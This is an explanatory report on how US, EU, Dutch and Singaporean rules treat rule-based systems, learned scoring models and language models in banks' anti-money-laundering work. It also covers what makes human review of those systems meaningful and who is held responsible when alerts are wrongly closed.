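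A bank can test whether its reviewers still read the drafts by planting errors in some of them. It might change an amount, add a namesake's conviction, or delete the line about the food festival next to the café. The bank would correct any errors the reviewers miss before anyone acts on the case. The share they catch would measure the skill Karataev describes, and the deleted line would show whether they notice omissions. US supervisors' guidance on models doesn't cover generative tools, so a bank would have to decide for itself whether to run this test.

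## Who answers for the decision

When a system misses a launderer or a reviewer accepts a bad draft, the authorities penalise the institution. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed its largest penalty against a broker-dealer, fining UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). Since 2021 US law has also required the duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme to stay with people in the United States whom supervisors can reach, so a bank can't pass that duty to its software. It is less settled how closely supervisors should examine the software, and how much work a person must do before a decision is really theirs.

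### What US supervisors count as a model

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued new guidance on the models banks use, known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaces the general guidance of 2011 and a 2021 statement on models for Bank Secrecy Act compliance. The 2021 statement covered how banks should classify their monitoring systems, avoid duplicate testing and make quick updates. The agencies put nothing specific in its place, the law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), so a model that looks for money mules now comes under the same general principles as one that forecasts loan losses.

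The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that relies on statistical, economic or financial theory and produces numerical estimates from the data a bank gives it. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind their design or use. OCBC's boosted trees would easily meet this definition, but the rule that caught the café in Ohio would not, because it adds up cash deposits and compares the total with $30,000.

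The words "design or use" leave some cases doubtful. If an analyst picks the $30,000 threshold from FFIEC's example, that is clearly a rule. If the analyst instead fits a statistical distribution to two years of cash deposits and sets the threshold at the 99.5th percentile, the design relies on statistical theory, although the system still only adds and compares. A points-based scorecard is probably a model if a regression chose the points, but probably not if a committee did. Orrick points out that the 2011 definition also covered methods based on "mathematical" theories, so some systems that banks used to validate as models may no longer count as models.

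### What validation involves

Validation means checking that a model performs as expected and finding out where it doesn't. The agencies divide it into three parts, one of which would be much harder than the others for a bank with a mule model like OCBC's.

To assess conceptual soundness, the validator examines the model's design, assumptions and choice of data. An obvious question is why the developers treated thousands of unlabelled customers as innocent. The agencies accept that theory may help little with some models, and that using measures of interpretability or comparing them with other models may be more practical.

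Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened. A lender can wait a year and see who defaulted, but a bank seldom learns who was laundering money. The validator will therefore usually have to compare scores with investigators' reports, which measures only how closely the scores match the investigators' judgments. Reviewing a sample of accounts that scored just below the cut-off gets somewhat closer to the truth.

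Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. For laundering, the criminals' habits belong on that list too.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If the need is urgent, the agencies allow a bank to use the model sooner, but the bank should limit that use or monitor the model more closely. The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. These expectations also apply to purchased models, even if the supplier keeps the code secret. The agencies generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than others, so an anti-money-laundering model should get one of the fuller reviews.

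The guidance is not binding, and the agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion in the old version. In a footnote, they reserve the power to act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

### Choosing between a rule, a model and a language model

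On paper, a bank has to do the most work for the learned model.

| | Rules | Learned scoring model | Language model that drafts or recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does SR 26-2 cover it? | No, unless statistical theory underpins it | Yes | No |
| Who sets the checks? | The bank | The bank, following the guidance's principles | The bank |
| Must the bank have its laundering programme independently tested? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
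| Can the authorities penalise the bank for reports it should have filed? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bottom two rows suggest that rules or a language model would not be less trouble for a compliance manager, though the top row might give that impression. TD Bank's penalties came from a rule-based system that the new guidance would not have covered. A bank that doesn't test its rules saves a little money but remains fully liable.

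The agencies' exclusion of generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" is stranger, because novelty is usually a reason for more checking. If a bank replaces a triage model that drops the lowest-scoring alerts with a language model that reads each alert and recommends whether to close it, the task and the possible harm are the same, but the new system falls outside the guidance. In Bretton AI's test, the best language model passed only 43% of cases. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must work out these concerns themselves.

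Many banks will combine all three. Where a bank uses rules to raise alerts, a model to rank them and a language model to draft reports, the guidance covers only the ranking. It does not cover errors in a threshold or a draft, or errors that start in one part and grow in the next. A sensible bank would test the whole chain, for instance by running old cases with known outcomes through it and comparing the final reports with the originals.

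Still, the guidance probably won't push many banks towards one technology. A bank risks no criticism merely for ignoring it, and its main reason to validate a model is that it may have to explain missed laundering to an enforcement lawyer.

### What examiners will ask about generative tools

In November the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework applies mostly to generative and agentic systems and, following a recent executive order, uses the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.

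The OCC wants examiners to judge a tool's risk by its possible consequences, the authority the bank has given it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. It gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, software that closes alerts is riskier than software that writes them up. But a one-sided draft can still determine the outcome of a case, even if the tool has no formal authority to decide it, and an examiner who looked only at the tool's permissions would miss this.

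Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help and says a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, which is similar to the assurance banks give about their suspicious activity reports.

The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

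### FinCEN's proposal

FinCEN would go further and give banks some credit for using AI. Under the rule it proposed on 7 April 2026, a bank that designs its anti-money-laundering programme properly would generally face enforcement or a significant supervisory action only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. Banking agencies would have to give FinCEN's Director 30 days' notice before taking such action, except in urgent cases.

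According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the Director would then weigh several factors, including how far the bank provides highly useful information to law enforcement and whether it uses "innovative tools such as artificial intelligence" that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. In the proposal itself, FinCEN (2026) adds that banks that experiment responsibly would face no extra risk of enforcement solely for using new technology. The proposal does not require any bank to adopt such technology.

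A bank would therefore get credit for evidence that its tool works. The best evidence would be a blind comparison of the new and old systems, but few banks have published one. If FinCEN accepts vendors' percentages instead, banks will get credit under the factor mostly for buying a tool.

Using AI would also do little to protect a bank in the worst cases. FinCEN's examples of failing to carry out a programme include monitoring systems that miss "material volumes or types of transactions", which closely describes TD Bank's unmonitored payments. A bank that launches a new product and never updates its programme could fail on design as well, in which case the higher bar for enforcement would not protect it.

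FinCEN also shares the industry's doubts about model risk management, and is concerned that rules for models of other kinds of risk may be "overly burdensome and ill-fitted" for illicit finance. FinCEN wrote this about the earlier guidance. Ten days later, the banking agencies issued SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser but still covers machine learning models that detect money laundering.

The new guidance has eased much of the burden, at least on paper. The complaint about poor fit still holds, because a validator can't compare scores with known launderers the way a lender's validator compares them with defaults. This is a good reason to use different tests, such as reviewing dropped alerts at random, but a weak reason to use fewer, since a model needs closer oversight when its errors go unnoticed than when they show up in the accounts.

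### Support, criticism and delay

Republicans French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, and Warren Davidson urged FinCEN to finish the rule in a June letter. They put compliance costs at $59 billion a year and blamed current enforcement for tens of millions of low-value filings, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). They also complained that regulators hold back AI by requiring "parallel processes" that undermine the commercial reason for adopting it.

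The complaint about running two systems in parallel is fair if a bank has to pay for both indefinitely. But a parallel run of a few months would produce the evidence of effectiveness that FinCEN's Director would want to see. FinCEN could set an end date for such runs without discouraging them.

Compliance Alliance's *Something Happening Here…What It Is Ain't Exactly Clear* objects to vague phrases in the proposal, such as "reasonably designed" and "in all material respects". The vagueness matters more because the proposal also raises the threshold for enforcement. Banks and examiners may spend their time arguing over whether a failure was "systemic" instead of repairing it.

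Other critics object to the general direction of US supervision. Agencies left agentic AI out of their guidance, and attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, citing AI-enabled risks, wants regulators to scrap recent limits on criticism by bank examiners, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That demand is not directly about FinCEN's proposal, but the proposal would add another limit of the same kind.

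Comments closed on 9 June. In July the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking agencies' April proposals, published a matching one. No final rule had appeared by early December 2026. FinCEN proposes that the rule take effect 12 months after it becomes final, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to “Fundamentally Reform” BSA/AML Compliance*, so banks can't rely on it before December 2027. The banking agencies also planned to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, but they do not seem to have done so yet.

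### Meaningful human intervention in the EU

From July 2027, Article 76 of the European Union's anti-money-laundering regulation will limit the data banks can use in automated and AI-assisted decisions and require banks to meet conditions on human intervention and customers' rights.

Point (b) covers decisions to start, refuse or continue a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the bank's customer due diligence. A person must intervene in these decisions in a "meaningful" way to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.

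The regulation doesn't define "meaningful". EU data protection authorities, interpreting a similar requirement in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), look for a reviewer who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

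### Sixty alerts a day

An investigator who clears 60 alerts in a seven-hour day has an average of seven minutes for each. If checking a claim takes a minute, that is enough time to check seven of the 20 claims in a typical draft report, with none left to look for an innocent explanation. On those figures alone, the review looks like a formality.

But point (b) doesn't list sending a suspicion report, or closing an alert unless the bank also changes the customer's due diligence as a result. Suppose the investigator closes 57 of the alerts and escalates three, which may lead to closer checks or a closed account. If the 57 take four minutes each, the other three can have 64 minutes each. The decisions that point (b) covers could then get a proper review, even though the average is seven minutes per alert.

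A bank can therefore comply with the law or break it with the same average decision time, depending on how it organises the day. If managers expect a decision every seven minutes, the three customers who may lose their accounts also get seven minutes each. A supervisor would need to know the time spent on each type of decision, which banks can usually extract from their case systems.

The supervisor should also look at how often reviewers disagree with the system, because time spent on a file doesn't prove that anyone thought about it. Suppose one in ten of a model's recommendations to close an account is wrong. A reviewer who spotted every error would approve 60 recommendations in a row only about once in 550 attempts. Even a reviewer who spotted half of them would do it about once in 22. So 60 straight approvals would be a strong sign that the reviewer isn't adding anything, unless the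 model is wrong much less often than one time in ten.

The requirement could take the most staff time for automated risk ratings, which attract less attention. Suppose a model rates a million customers every month and changes the rating of 2% of them, and each change raises or lowers the due diligence that customer receives. Reviewing each of the 20,000 changes for seven minutes would take about 2,300 hours, or 17 people working full time. Banks will want to argue that a person who approves the rating method and checks a sample has intervened. That is difficult to argue because the text applies to "any decision", although the argument seems more persuasive for a slightly lower rating than for a closed account.

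Point (b) protects customers from wrong decisions against them. It does little to help find laundering, because it mostly doesn't cover the 57 quick closures, where a launderer might go undetected.

### Explaining a decision to the customer

Under point (c), a customer can get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report. The exception fits the ban on telling customers that a bank has reported them. But a bank that reports a customer and closes the account for the same reasons will find it hard to explain the closure without revealing the report.

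Suppose a bank closes an account that received 14 payments of $900. It could probably tell the owner that it did so because it couldn't establish why so many strangers had sent money that left within the hour. It could not mention its suspicious activity report, or word the letter so that the owner could infer one. If the payments were for a shared villa, the owner could then send the bank the booking.

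How much detail the customer can expect is uncertain. In a 2025 case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. The court suggested that it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result. That helps a loan applicant, but telling a suspected launderer "we would not have closed your account if you had used your own phone" would also help the next money mule avoid detection. Banks will have to explain the facts that troubled them without revealing the cut-offs, and courts will have to decide how much detail is enough.

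American customers have no matching right under the Bank Secrecy Act, but American banks are allowed to tell customers more than many of them do. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed in September 2026 that the secrecy of a suspicious activity report doesn't extend to the underlying facts and transactions. A bank may ask a customer where money came from, or say that it closed an account over suspected fraud, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists.

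### Why the AI Act adds little

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by use. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect financial fraud. It doesn't mention banks' monitoring for money laundering, so on an ordinary reading a transaction-monitoring model is not high-risk. The Act's preamble also says that financial intelligence units analysing information under anti-money-laundering law should not count as law enforcement for this purpose.

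A model could still be classed as high-risk if a bank reused its laundering score to decide on loans. The Act also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A model that starts with suspicious payments and leaves the judgment to an investigator should fall well outside this ban, but one that flagged new customers as likely launderers from their age and birthplace would come much closer to it.

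As a result, the Act's best provision on human review does not apply to banks. It requires high-risk systems to let their overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 76 requires meaningful human intervention but does not mention automation bias, the bias most likely to make that intervention ineffective.

### bunq and the Dutch central bank

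The best-known court case about automated laundering checks is bunq v De Nederlandsche Bank. Bunq is a Dutch app-based bank. Its supervisor, the central bank De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), had ordered it to change its customer checks. One complaint was that bunq didn't ask each new customer about the purpose of the relationship, as DNB expected. Bunq relied more on grouping customers and analysing their account activity.

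In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, largely sided with bunq on this point. The law required banks to achieve certain results but let them choose the method. DNB therefore had to show that bunq's method fell short of the law, not just that it differed from the one DNB preferred. The tribunal upheld some of DNB's other complaints, including one about checks on politically exposed persons.

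The ruling helps any bank that wants to replace a questionnaire with data, whether the bank uses machine learning or a good set of rules. Bunq presented it as a victory for AI, but the tribunal didn't measure whether bunq's analysis found more launderers, and it didn't rule that machine learning satisfies the law. The ruling also didn't excuse bunq from investigating what its systems found. In 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million for poor follow-up of signs of possible laundering in 2021 and 2022.

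The ruling also interpreted Dutch law as it stood before the new EU regulation. From 2027, a bank in bunq's position will still have some freedom to choose its methods, but it will have to show meaningful human intervention where Article 76 requires it.

### Singapore's single framework

In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk that would apply to all financial institutions. The guidelines would cover learned and generative systems together, unlike the US agencies' approach, and would also cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for oversight. Institutions would list their AI systems and assess each one by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it.

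Under this approach, OCBC would assess both the model that scores possible mules and the language model that explains the scores to analysts. The useful test is how much the bank relies on each model. The language model makes no formal decisions, but if analysts stop opening the underlying records, the bank relies on it heavily. A bank could show how much it relies on the language model by measuring how often analysts look beyond the summary.

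### Whose name is on the file

The case for human review is strongest where the reviewer has information the system lacks. An investigator can find out that a food festival next door explains a café's unusual deposits, phone the owner, or notice that a news story is about someone else. Review also gives customers someone to persuade. Because the bank has to name a reviewer, it has to employ one, which keeps some knowledge of laundering inside the bank.

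*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight asked of them, so requiring it makes faulty systems look acceptable. The card-fraud experiments offer some support, since explanations changed how confident analysts felt without improving their decisions. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when a system under human oversight fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, who had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash.

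An investigator who clears 60 alerts a day clears about 13,000 a year. If one in 200 of those closures is wrong, the investigator is named on more than 60 wrong closures a year. The files don't name the manager who chose the daily figure of 60 or the committee that set the model's cut-off, so when an examiner finds ten of the bad files, the easy remedy is to retrain the investigator.

US authorities have sometimes held more senior people responsible. In 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, formerly U.S. Bank's chief operational risk officer, $450,000 over failures that included the bank's cap on alerts. The investigators had reviewed what the system gave them, and FinCEN penalized an executive responsible for the system. This is one case, and the fine came years after the cap, but it shows that the authorities can hold people other than the investigator named on the file responsible.

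The critics are right about reviews that last seven minutes an alert, but their argument weakens as reviewers get more time and real power to overrule the system. A bank can assign responsibility to the people who control the decision by recording, with each closed alert, the model version, the cut-off, the daily target and the manager who approved them. An examiner who found the ten bad files could then see whether one careless investigator closed them or everyone working to that target made the same mistake.
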